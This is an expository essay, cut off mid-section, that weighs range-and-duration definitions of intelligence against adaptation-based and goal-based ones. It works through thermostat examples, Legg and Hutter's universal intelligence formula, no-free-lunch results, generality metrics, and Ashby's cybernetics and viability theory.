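# Does operating in more situations, for longer, define intelligence? Adaptability and goal pursuit compared

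## The claim and the definitions it competes with

The word "intelligence" covers a family of capacities that people have in different degrees and that many researchers also attribute to animals and machines. Urbina and Dillon (2024) describe the common understanding of the word as the capacity for thinking, reasoning, understanding, learning from experience and acting logically. Psychologists, dictionary editors and computer scientists have written dozens of definitions, which agree on little beyond this. The choice among them matters most when comparing systems that have little in common, such as a child, a crow and a chess program. A list of human mental abilities is of little use for that comparison, so several writers have tried to define intelligence by what a system can do in its surroundings, whatever goes on inside it.

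Under one proposal, a system is more intelligent if it can operate in a wider range of situations and keep doing so for longer. It does not have to adapt, so a system that never changes its behaviour can rank as high as one that does. A public discussion thread from 2019 states the view this way and draws conclusions from it about health and ethics. The thread is an example of the view rather than an authority on it.

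Someone could accept the proposal's claim that range matters but deny that duration does, since a chess program that plays brilliantly for an hour and then crashes has still played brilliantly. Someone else could accept both claims but insist that a system that never learns is not intelligent. The proposal also needs a standard for what counts as operating before range or duration means anything. Without one, boulders could count as intelligent because they last a long time in many environments.

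Two established families of definitions compete with the proposal. Many psychologists and some computer scientists define intelligence as the ability to adapt, which the proposal treats as optional. Others define it as the ability to achieve an objective across varied environments. This is closer to the proposal, since both consider the range of situations a system can handle, but it requires the system to achieve its objective rather than just keep running.

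### Environment, policy and objective

A thermostat can illustrate the terms "environment", "objective" and "policy". Its environment is everything outside it that responds to its actions and supplies its observations, including the boiler, the rooms, the weather and the people who open windows. Its objective is the standard by which outcomes count as better or worse for it, whoever set that standard. Here the household set the objective, which is to have the house warm from seven in the morning. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from everything it has observed so far. For a plain thermostat with a timer, the policy from six o'clock is to switch the boiler on whenever the reading is below 20 degrees and off otherwise.

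In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter also describe an agent and an environment that take turns sending each other signals. Each observation the agent receives comes with a number, the reward, that shows how good the agent's situation is. One of their examples, which would suit a heating system, assigns a reward of 0 to "cold", 1 to "warm", 0.3 to "hot" and 0 to "roasting".

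Suppose a second device works like the thermostat but also records how long the house takes to warm up and adjusts its starting time accordingly. A timber house takes half an hour to warm up and a stone house takes three hours. Both devices start at six on the first morning, and the household is up and at home from seven to ten. In the timber house, both devices have the house warm by seven every morning. In the stone house, the plain thermostat provides only one warm hour out of three every morning. The learning device does the same on the first morning, but from the second morning it starts at four and provides all three. Over ten mornings in the stone house, the plain thermostat provides 10 warm hours out of a possible 30, and the learning device provides 28.

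Both devices react to the temperature, but only the learning device uses evidence about which house it is in. That makes its policy adaptive and the plain thermostat's non-adaptive. Using this evidence also changes the device's operating range, the set of environments in which a system meets a stated standard. If the standard is a warm house at seven on nine mornings out of ten, the plain thermostat's range includes only the timber house, while the learning device's range includes both houses.

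So far the example favours adaptation, but an installer who has worked in both kinds of house can set the plain thermostat to start at four. It then delivers 30 warm hours out of 30 in either house without learning anything, two more than the learning device managed in the stone house. This uses more fuel, because the timber house is now warm at half past four, two hours earlier than with the old setting. The extra fuel counts against the thermostat only if the household's objective includes the heating bill. The proposal is at least right that a system can have a wide operating range without adaptation if one fixed rule happens to be good enough for every environment in the range.

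### Adapting and achieving goals

The psychologist Rudolf Pintner gave a typical definition from the adaptation family: "Ability to adapt oneself adequately to relatively new situations in life." Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence more strictly in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The qualification excludes a program that sorts a list, because it has a complete procedure for its task. Wang points out that most people do not call such a program intelligent, though it is useful. The installer's thermostat would not qualify either. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a peer-reviewed reply to Wang, credits this definition with capturing many key components of intelligence but suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger part, which would bring the definition closer to the way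 people speak of clever animals and human experts.

The other family of definitions equates intelligence with success at achieving goals. Legg and Hutter's definition reads: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." More recently, *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) emphasises a "maximal capacity for completing novel goals successfully", for both people and machines. The word "novel" brings in some adaptability, since a system may have no ready answer for a goal it has never met before.

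Definitions based on adaptation and definitions based on goals overlap in the work of Robert Sternberg, a psychologist usually associated with adaptation. He defines "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever a person wants to attain in life, within that person's sociocultural context, which is effectively a goal definition. He has also argued that every intelligent ability contributes in some way to biological adaptation.

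Legg and Hutter derived their definition from what they took to be perhaps the most common view among experts on human intelligence, that it is the ability to operate successfully in uncertain environments by learning from experience. They inferred from the mention of success that the agent must have a goal, and from the mention of learning that the environment must hold surprises, so that the agent faces a range of possibilities nobody can fully anticipate. Their final definition keeps the goal and the range but drops the word "learning", and with it any explicit mention of adaptation.

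A year later, Legg and Hutter (2007) defended their decision not to mention learning and adaptation explicitly in their definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* gathers some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and organisations, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The three features they found recurring were interaction with an environment, success by some objective, and the ability to adapt to different objectives and environments. Their one-sentence definition is meant to combine all three. They write that learning and adapting are "implicit" in it because these capacities enable an agent to succeed in a wide range of environments.

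This makes adaptation a means to success, not part of intelligence itself. If a system succeeds just as widely without adapting, the definition does not rate it lower. On this point, Legg and Hutter are closer to the proposal than to Wang. In practice, they differ from the proposal in their view of the range of environments. The installer could choose four o'clock in advance because he knew both kinds of house, but nobody can choose in advance for a kind of house no one has seen. Whether adaptation is necessary therefore depends on which environments the range contains and how much the designer knew about them.

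About a quarter of the definitions in the collection use "adapt" or "adjust", and many others mention learning. Ten of the 18 definitions by AI researchers mention goals or ends, while none of the 18 from dictionaries and organisations does. H. Masum's "doing well at a broad range of tasks" is close to the first half of the proposal and doesn't mention learning. Duration hardly appears, and the closest reference to it is Kevin Warwick's "the mental ability to sustain successful life". Roger Schank's definition is the furthest from the proposal. He says that intelligence means getting better over time, so the installer's thermostat has none, because it worked correctly from its first morning.

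### Three meanings of adaptation

Arguments about whether adaptation is necessary easily go wrong because people use the word for at least three processes, each of which changes something different.

In selection over generations, a population changes. When a drug kills most of the bacteria in a patient, the resistant ones leave more descendants and the population becomes resistant, though no single bacterium need have changed. In learning within a lifetime, one individual changes, as the device did when it learned about the stone house. In redesign, someone else makes the change, as the installer did. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, mentions a purer case, in which researchers built AI systems specifically to solve IQ test problems. Such a system does fit the tests, but the researchers did much of the thinking that produced the fit.

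The proposal makes adaptation optional only in the sense of learning, meaning a change in behaviour, in response to experience, that improves results by the objective. Barring luck, a policy that works in many environments comes from selection, design, or the system's own experience, and the proposal would be much less plausible if it treated all three as optional. An opponent could correctly reply that every good thermostat embodies somebody's trial and error, but that trial and error was done by its makers rather than by the thermostat.

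A definition that rewards long operation has to specify where a system ends and its makers begin before it can rank anything, and this boundary is not always obvious. For example, engineers might rewrite a program every month in response to its failures. If the engineers are part of the system, it learns and may run for decades, but if they are not, each version is a separate program that lasts a month and doesn't learn.

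According to the *Encyclopedia Britannica* entry in Legg and Hutter's collection, one can adapt by changing oneself, changing the environment or finding a new one. Someone in a cold house, for example, can change their behaviour by putting on a jumper, lighting the stove or moving out.

### How to judge a definition

Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to argue that any one definition of intelligence is objectively correct. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty with "probability" in the mid-twentieth century. He treated the task as explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one, and asked whether the replacement was satisfactory rather than whether it was true. He set four requirements: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Wang adopted these requirements for intelligence. Chen has since applied them to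 six definitions, including environmental adaptation and reward maximisation, looking for one that allows fair comparison between people and AI systems.

Similarity means that the new concept should work in most cases where people already use the old one, though Carnap tolerates considerable differences. His example is "fish", which in everyday speech once included whales and seals. Zoologists excluded them and got a more useful concept. Chen's example of a definition that fails the similarity requirement is intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres. The proposal risks a similar failure because it can count hardiness, which is survival in many environments through physical toughness rather than choice of action. If it ranks a boulder above a crow, it no longer matches how people use the word "intelligence". A defender can avoid this by counting only the range that results from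 a system's choice of actions, but "more situations, for longer" does not include that restriction.

On exactness, Chen warns against definitions that rely on words such as "broad", "deep" and "complex", since readers can interpret them as they please. Legg and Hutter's "wide range" is also vague on its own, but they supply a way to weigh environments with a formula they call universal intelligence. "More situations" is just as vague and has no formula yet. For example, it is unclear whether a house at 15 degrees is a different situation from the same house at 16. Definitions by adaptation are inexact too, because of the three meanings above.

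Carnap calls a concept fruitful if it helps scientists state general laws. Chen turns this into two practical checks: whether testing for the property is feasible, and whether a system that does better in the test also does better in similar conditions outside it. The proposal does well on the first check, at least for duration, since anyone can record how long a machine runs. The second is harder, especially for non-adaptive systems. A designer can tune a fixed policy to exactly the environments in the test, as with the AI systems built for IQ problems, and the measured range will then be a poor guide to how the system copes elsewhere.

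Carnap ranks simplicity last and uses it only to choose between concepts that do about equally well on his other criteria. Simplicity is the proposal's best point, since the proposal defines intelligence without learning and apparently without an objective. But it may assume an objective after all, because saying that a system still "operates" and has not broken down applies a standard of better and worse, which is what an objective is.

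The requirements conflict with each other. Chen rejects any definition that is seriously deficient in one of them, while Wang expects a compromise in which each researcher weights them subjectively. Chen ultimately prefers a definition outside both rival families, one that combines the ability to predict with the ability to benefit from predictions.

### Which definitions researchers accept

Wang separates a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets out how a researcher wants to use it. Surveys of expert opinion are relevant to dictionary definitions. They can show how closely a definition matches current use, but not whether it is exact or fruitful.

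Monett and Lewis (2018), in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, presented what they called preliminary results from a survey of opinions on definitions of human and machine intelligence, held by a range of professionals. By Wang's account, the survey turned up hundreds of definitions. Lewis's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"* asked recipients to pass the invitation on to anyone they thought would be interested, so the respondents were not a random sample of experts. People with strong views on the subject probably answered more often than others, which could skew any ranking of definitions based on the survey.

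A newer survey gives firmer figures, although its respondents were also volunteers. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025, mostly from academics, in fields from language processing and machine learning to neuroscience. Respondents ticked the criteria that mattered for their own notion of intelligence. About 86% chose generalization, about 83% chose adaptability, about 83% chose reasoning, and 55% chose goal achievement. Their choices on these criteria did not differ significantly by occupation, career stage or research area.

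The short explanations beside each criterion weaken the survey's apparent preference for adaptation over goals. The survey explained goal achievement as accomplishing defined objectives and optimizing for specific tasks, which is much narrower than success across a wide range of environments. It explained adaptability as "making sense of new environments and/or handling novel tasks", but a system can handle a novel task without changing its behaviour, as the installer's thermostat does in a house it has never heated before. The most popular criterion, generalization, meant successfully handling new types of data and situations, which is close to what the proposal means by range. Respondents who ticked it also tended to tick adaptability, and this correlation (0.45) was the strongest in the survey, so most of these researchers may never have had reason to distinguish the two. None of the criteria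 concerned how long a system can keep going.

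## How to measure a range of environments

Ranking systems by the range of situations they operate in requires deciding which situations to include, how much weight to give each, and how well a system must do in a situation to count as operating there. Different choices can reverse the ranking even when everyone agrees on how the systems perform.

Suppose two systems face the same four environments and get a score between 0 and 1 in each. A specialist scores 1.0 in the first environment and 0.1 in each of the other three. A generalist scores 0.5 in all four.

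| Way of measuring | Specialist | Generalist | Who comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.325 | 0.5 | Generalist |
| Average with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | Specialist |
| Score in the worst environment | 0.1 | 0.5 | Generalist |
| Environments passed, pass mark 0.6 | 1 | 0 | Specialist |
| Environments passed, pass mark 0.4 | 1 | 4 | Generalist |

Each row suits a different need. Uneven weights make sense for an owner who will use the system in the first environment seven days out of ten. The worst case makes sense for an owner who cannot choose the environment and cannot tolerate a failure. A pass mark makes sense when partial success is useless, as with a bridge that reaches only halfway across a river.

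Even with equal weights, a system's average depends on how someone draws up the list of environments. Suppose the first environment is a house at 15 degrees, and a more careful observer lists it as three environments, at 14, 15 and 16 degrees. The specialist scores 1.0 in all three, so its average over the six environments rises to 0.55 and it overtakes the generalist, although neither system has changed.

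Scales of generality for AI have the same difficulty. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised an earlier scheme for sorting systems into only "narrow" and "general". They proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered, the highest covering the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Five levels are more informative than two, but someone still has to list the tasks and decide what counts as mastery.

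Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim about artificial general intelligence is undefined, rather than false, unless it specifies a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing power, memory, practice and time. Majumdar then reduces performance to one number, using either the average over the distribution or the highest score that the system reaches on all but a small share of the tasks.

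With the uneven weights above and an allowed share of 30%, the specialist scores 1.0 on Majumdar's second measure, because the environment it has mastered carries exactly 70% of the weight. Moving one percentage point of weight from that environment to any other lowers the specialist's score to 0.1. Majumdar proves more generally that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can stop a system from counting as general. Averages are much steadier, and the same shift lowers the specialist's average only from 0.73 to 0.721. Defining operating range with a pass mark, as the proposal seems to require, will probably make some verdicts this sensitive to small changes in the weights.

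In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that any choice of weights can be right. They argue that if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about equally plausible will always give a very different number. They also point out that the human range is narrow, since almost all our plans would quickly fail in the deep sea, the middle of the sky or interstellar space. They conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, and that any reduction of these to a single scale is arbitrary.

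We can rank some systems without choosing specific weights. If one system does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, it ranks higher whatever positive weights we give the environments. In the earlier example, the learning device ranks above the plain thermostat set to six o'clock because they do equally well in the timber house and the learning device does better in the stone one.

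However, this only works for short lists. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no policy beats another in this way over all computable environments (those a computer program could simulate). For any two policies that behave differently, there is an environment that runs normally until they first act differently, and from then on gives one the full reward and the other nothing.

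### Legg and Hutter's formula

The best-known attempt to settle the list and the weights in advance comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They include every computable environment and give simpler ones more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the system's policy and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment may involve chance, as long as a computer can calculate the probabilities. Legg and Hutter exclude uncomputable environments because nobody could use a computer to test a system in one, and most have little structure to learn.

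V(π, μ) is the expected total reward for the policy π in the environment μ, and it lies between 0 and 1. It corresponds to the scores in the four-environment example. The formula takes the reward as given and does not specify who should choose it.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long irregular string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

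The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit description has a weight of 1/2,048. The environments can't all have equal weight because there are infinitely many of them.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next. An intelligent system should predict 10, and under these weights such predictions score better on average.

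Sensible choices don't always succeed. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to one ten-dollar note after another and hands it over whenever the player says "yes". Saying "yes" in the thirteenth round is sensible given what the player knows, but the questioner then shoots anyone who says it. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. This is a reason to judge a system over many environments rather than by its success in one. Worst-case performance can't distinguish between systems either, because E includes an environment that gives no reward whatever the system does, so every policy has a worst case of zero.

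To see how the weights affect the scores, suppose (unrealistically) that the specialist's favourite environment has a 2-bit description and the other three have 5-bit descriptions. The favourite then has a weight of 1/4 and the others 1/32 each, so the specialist scores 0.26 and the generalist 0.17. If the favourite environment takes 5 bits and the others take 2 each, the generalist scores 0.39 and the specialist 0.11.

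Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, second from the bottom. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. It ranks below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. A learner that also remembers the previous round ranks higher because it can discover patterns such as "alternate between up and down". A learner that looks two steps ahead ranks higher still. It will give up a small reward for resting at the bottom of a playground slide to climb up and collect a larger one on the way down.

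Each of these improvements makes the system more adaptable, although the formula has no term for adaptability. A system that looked up its actions in an impossibly large table would score the same as one that reasoned its way to the same actions, and Legg and Hutter accept this. To score well, the table would need an entry for every history the system might observe, so the system's actions would still depend on evidence about which environment it was in.

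### Objections to the formula

One objection is that no program can compute K, the length of an environment's shortest description, for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they have offered a definition, not a test, and compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence. That definition is useful even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, and statisticians check for as many as they can.

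A tester could similarly generate programs at random, run the system in the environments they describe, and weight the results by program length. The tester could also replace K with a computable measure that counts running time as well as length. The C-Test, by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, did this for letter sequences such as "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m" and has a complexity of 9. It gave reasonable results when people took it. The reply defends the definition well, but any score for a real system will be an estimate that depends on which finite sample of environments the tester drew.

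Another objection is that the weights are concentrated on simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine a system's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter agree that short programs contribute by far the most. Some concentration is unavoidable, because when infinitely many weights have a finite total, a finite number of environments must account for nearly all of it. But a critic can dispute whether the simplest environments are the right ones to favour.

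For most practical purposes, the agent that scores highest across all environments is probably not the best one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula. AIXI starts with no knowledge of Earth, so agents with much built-in knowledge do better here, and nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. Google's self-driving system is a specialist that would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but its passengers give nearly all the weight to how it performs on roads.

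The most serious objection is that the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. The length of a program depends on the computer it runs on, just as the length of a text depends on the language. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to each description. Legg and Hutter admit that this can still change the relative intelligence of two agents. A 20-bit translation program can change a weight by a factor of about a million. In the four-environment example, a factor of 8 was enough to reverse the ranking.

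Leike and Hutter show that, with a suitable reference machine, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, including the policy of doing nothing. To make a policy score well, they construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the system follows that policy, and permanently stops giving rewards after the first deviation. They then choose a machine on which this environment has a very short description, so that it dominates the sum. AIXI can also score near the minimum, if nearly all the weight goes to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards every other first action forever. The paper concludes that the intelligence score, whose formula Hutter had co-written eight years earlier, is entirely subjective unless someone can justify a particular machine.

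A natural machine could plausibly give more sensible results than these contrived ones, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity. They expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent systems, and reported that the ranking of their simple learners was not very sensitive to natural choices. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to define naturalness by how easily machines imitate each other, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translation program to and from a standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. A complexity limit also works better against machines rigged to favour an elaborate policy, which they have to describe, than against those that favour "do nothing", which has a very short description.

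The formula is still an improvement on "more situations" because it specifies a list of environments and their weights, so critics can see exactly which choices are arbitrary. Those choices remain arbitrary, and a supporter of the proposal would have to make and defend similar ones.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Someone who distrusts every choice of weights might want to count all possible environments equally. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, apply to this case. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the version for optimisation, in which every algorithm has the same average performance across all possible problems.

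Suppose a house warms up either fast or slowly on each of three mornings, and a device that has seen the first two must predict the third. There are eight possible sequences. A device that always predicts "fast" is right in exactly four of them, and so is one that predicts a repeat of the second morning, and one that predicts its opposite. For any two mornings the device has seen, one possible sequence ends in "fast" and one in "slow", so if all eight are equally likely, the first two mornings don't help it predict the third.

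*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states the general case. With n inputs and k possible labels for each, there are kⁿ possible functions. After m observations, k^(n−m) of them still fit the data, and if all the functions were equally likely at first, the remaining ones are still equally likely. Testing guesses on more data until one succeeds doesn't help predict the labels of inputs that remain unseen.

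The theorem therefore rules out any claim that one learner is better than all others when performance is averaged equally over every conceivable environment. It also rules out the claim that learning beats a fixed rule whatever the environments are like, so it is as much a problem for definitions based on adaptation as for the proposal.

It doesn't rule out much else, because its assumption of equal likelihood is so strong. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* points out that intelligence is no use in a completely random world, so intelligence only has to do well in worlds with some regularities. Suppose, in the example, that houses usually stay the same, so that "always fast" and "always slow" have a probability of 0.3 each and the other six sequences share the remaining 0.4. The device that predicts a repeat of the previous morning can exploit this regularity and is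 now right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the fixed rule and 27% for the device that predicts the opposite.

Some critics used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter likewise reply that it doesn't apply, because their weights are far from equal. They leave open whether another theorem might limit what computable agents can score, but knew of none.

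*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* explains that the more regularities a definition assumes, the better a system can exploit them, but the fewer problems the definition covers. A measure of range has to fall between weighting all possible environments equally, where all systems tie, and testing a single known environment, where a specialist is unbeatable.

### Separating generality from capability

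A savant and a simple household assistant might solve the same number of problems, even if the savant's include a few very hard ones and the assistant's are all easy. A single average would not distinguish them. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) instead uses two numbers that both depend on the difficulty of the problems.

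Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that a system solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under this curve, ∫ψ(h)dh. Let M = ∫h·ψ(h)dh, which is larger when more successes come at high difficulties. The spread of the system's successes is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and its generality is 1/S. A system is fully general if it solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it.

The table shows three imaginary systems with the same capability, on problems with difficulties from 0 to 10. The last column shows generality rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

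| What the system solves | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Half of the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything harder | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

On this measure, a system can score above zero in every environment and still not be very general. The generalist from the earlier example is fully general if it gets its 0.5 by solving the easier half of the problems in each environment. If it instead solves a random half at every difficulty, its rescaled generality is 0. The specialist also gets 0 if it solves everything in its best environment and a tenth of the problems at each difficulty elsewhere.

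Hernández-Orallo and colleagues justify the focus on easy problems by pointing out that resources are limited. If all problems are equally likely and equally rewarding, a system with a limited brain or computer gains most by solving the easy ones first.

Their experiments show that one test-taker can be more capable than another but less general. They compared 48 people and 12 computer programs on letter series. Two of the programs, which look for arithmetic progressions, were among the most capable but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and failed on simple series of other kinds. In a maze test with 496 people, about 13% had a rescaled generality below 0, which indicates that they did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. On a test designed for simple reinforcement-learning programs, however, the programs were about as capable as the people and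 more general. All these programs date from 2021 or earlier, so the results illustrate the method better than they describe current AI.

The method doesn't require sorting problems into kinds, but it does need a scale of difficulty, and different scales give different results. The researchers applied two scales to the same 419 programs for classifying iris flowers. On one scale, the more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32), and on the other they tended to be slightly more general (0.11). When there is no natural scale, researchers can derive a problem's difficulty from how many other systems fail it, but then a system's generality depends on which other systems were tested.

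### Survival or a goal as the pass mark

The measures so far assume that somebody has already decided what success is. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, makes that decision an explicit part of the formula. The paper defines "adaptive reach" as

A(π; μ) = E[S(π, e)], averaged over environments e drawn from μ

In this formula μ is a distribution over environments, not a single environment as in Legg and Hutter's. S(π, e) is the probability that the system π meets the standard in environment e. The standard can be achieving a goal or remaining viable, which means staying within the limits outside which the system ceases to exist or function. If the standard is viability, adaptive reach is close to the first half of the proposal, but we must also choose how long the system has to survive. If the standard is a goal, adaptive reach is close to Legg and Hutter's definition.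 Djordjevic also allows worst-case and pass-mark versions, so all the disagreements in this section's first table can arise again.

Despite its name, adaptive reach doesn't require adaptation. If the standard is a warm house at seven, the thermostat that the installer set to four o'clock scores perfectly across both houses. Adaptive reach also doesn't exclude hardiness, so Djordjevic separately requires useful internal structure, which means information inside the system about the parts of the world that matter for its survival or goal. This requirement excludes a boulder, which has no such information. A third quantity in the paper, how efficiently a system acquires such structure, concerns learning rather than range.

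A small simulation in the paper shows why range needs measuring. The right action depends on one bit of what a system observes, and the rest is noise. One system learns the rule, and another memorises the correct action for each observation, noise included. Both are right every time in the environment where they trained, but across 1,000 environments with different amounts of noise, with a pass mark of 0.8, the rule learner has a reach of 1.00 and the memoriser 0.54. A third system, which memorises only the noise, has a reach of 0. The author, who founded a company that makes AI tools, built the example to illustrate the definition, so it is not independent evidence that adaptive reach predicts anything about real systems.

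### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked what a system needs to have a wide range. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), concerns a regulator that has to keep some outcome steady despite disturbances. The table gives the temperature of a room for three kinds of weather and three possible responses.

| Disturbance | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
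|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 20° | 10° | 0° |
| Mild day | 30° | 20° | 10° |
| Hot day | 40° | 30° | 20° |

A regulator with all three responses can keep the room at 20 degrees every day. Without cooling, the best it can do is 20 degrees on cold and mild days and 30 on hot ones. With only one response, the room will have three different temperatures. In general, if each response leads to a different outcome for every disturbance, as in each column here, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With 64 disturbances and 8 responses, there will be at least 8 different outcomes.

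The law gives the minimum number of responses a system needs, but a system with enough responses may still choose the wrong one. The number needed also depends on the pass mark. If any temperature from 10 to 30 degrees is acceptable, the system can do nothing on all three days and still pass.

The condition on the columns also helps separate hardiness from skill. A boulder has only one "response", but the outcome is the same in rain, frost and sunshine, so the law doesn't require it to have more. A tortoise's shell works similarly against many predators. When the outcome of a fixed response does change with the disturbance, a system can widen its range only by having more responses and matching them to the disturbance.

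Matching responses to disturbances requires only reaction, not adaptation. A plain thermostat with heating and cooling can handle all three days by reading the current temperature, without learning anything about the climate. The installer's thermostat needs only one starting time, because four o'clock gives the same outcome in both kinds of house. If the household's objective includes fuel use, the outcomes differ, and the thermostat needs two starting times and a way to detect which kind of house it is in.

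## What operating for longer adds

Unless a measure of range specifies a period, an hour of operation in an environment counts the same as a century. The choice of period can reverse a ranking. Suppose machine A has a 90% chance of surviving each year, while machine B has a 50% chance of failing in its first year but runs for another thirty if it survives that one. A's chance of lasting one year is 90%, against 50% for B. Over ten years, A's chance falls to 35%, while B's is still 50%.

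### Essential variables

A measure of how long a system operates also needs a definition of when operation ends. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby based this on "essential variables", such as blood glucose, which must stay within certain limits for an organism to live. He called behaviour adaptive if it keeps these variables within those limits. This definition covers more than learning, since his examples are inborn mechanisms that regulate glucose without learning.

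Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* defines survival precisely, using the example of a cat and a mouse. Some of the mouse's possible states count as being alive, and the mouse survives an attack by the cat if it ends up in one of them. If the mouse is so skilled that no attack can take it out of this set of states, mathematicians call the set stable. Ashby concluded that theorems about stability are also theorems about survival.

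Whether a system is stable depends on the limits someone chooses. Ashby describes a water-bath thermostat set to 37 degrees. After a disturbance to 40 degrees, one such thermostat might keep the water between 36 and 40 from then on. It is stable within those limits but not within narrower ones.

Ashby also gave a reason not to equate stability with intelligence. A stable system matches its response to the disturbance, and even a pendulum does this. When we push it to one side, a force pulls it back in the opposite direction. Some people had regarded such matching as intelligent and peculiar to living things.

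### The homeostat

In 1948, Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could stabilise itself. Each of its four units had a magnet that could swing to either side, and electrical connections let each magnet's position affect the others. The magnets' angles were the essential variables. After a push, the magnets returned to the centre under some settings of the connections, but under others they swung further until one reached its limit. That unit then switched to new settings, which Ashby had picked at random, and kept switching until the magnets settled.

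This ability is called ultrastability. In a lecture on the subject, Di Paolo (2006) distinguishes two types of disturbance. An ordinary regulator can handle a push on a magnet, but if someone reverses a connection, the machine has to reorganise itself. Di Paolo says that, described this way, the homeostat has learned. But if we treat the positions of the switches as part of the machine's state, it is one machine following one rule throughout. In the terms used here, its policy is fixed but adaptive, because its actions depend on what earlier failures revealed about the connections.

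This kind of learning works only if the learner survives its failures. If one setting in twenty is stable, the machine will fail 19 times on average before it succeeds. An animal that searched like this for a way to control its blood glucose would need a warning level well short of the fatal level.

### The viability kernel

A system can be within all its limits and already have no way of staying there. Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, deals with such cases. If K is the set of all states within the limits, the viability kernel is

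Viab(K) = the states in K from which some course of action keeps the system in K for good

Suppose a car is heading for a wall, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 5 metres per second every second. It stays within its limits as long as it doesn't hit the wall. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop. If the wall is 30 metres away and the car is doing 15 metres per second, it needs 22.5 metres, so it can stop in time and is in the kernel. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres. The car is still within its limits, but it is outside the kernel because it will crash whatever the driver does.

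The kernel depends on the car and the road, not on the driver, so a driver who never brakes will crash even when starting inside it. To credit a system for its policy, we could count the states from which that policy keeps it within its limits, excluding those from which doing nothing would also work. A boulder would then get no credit, while a careful driver would get credit for every state in which braking was necessary.

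Requiring a system to survive forever is usually too strict where chance is involved, because some rare accident will eventually end almost any system. We can instead ask from which states a system can survive for a given period, with a given probability, by following some policy. But someone has to choose the period and the probability.

### Long-run growth and bet-hedging

A population can also grow or shrink, so whether it still exists after a given period only crudely measures how well it is lasting. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A risky strategy multiplies a population by 3 in a good year and by 0.2 in a bad one, while a steady strategy multiplies it by 1.1 every year.

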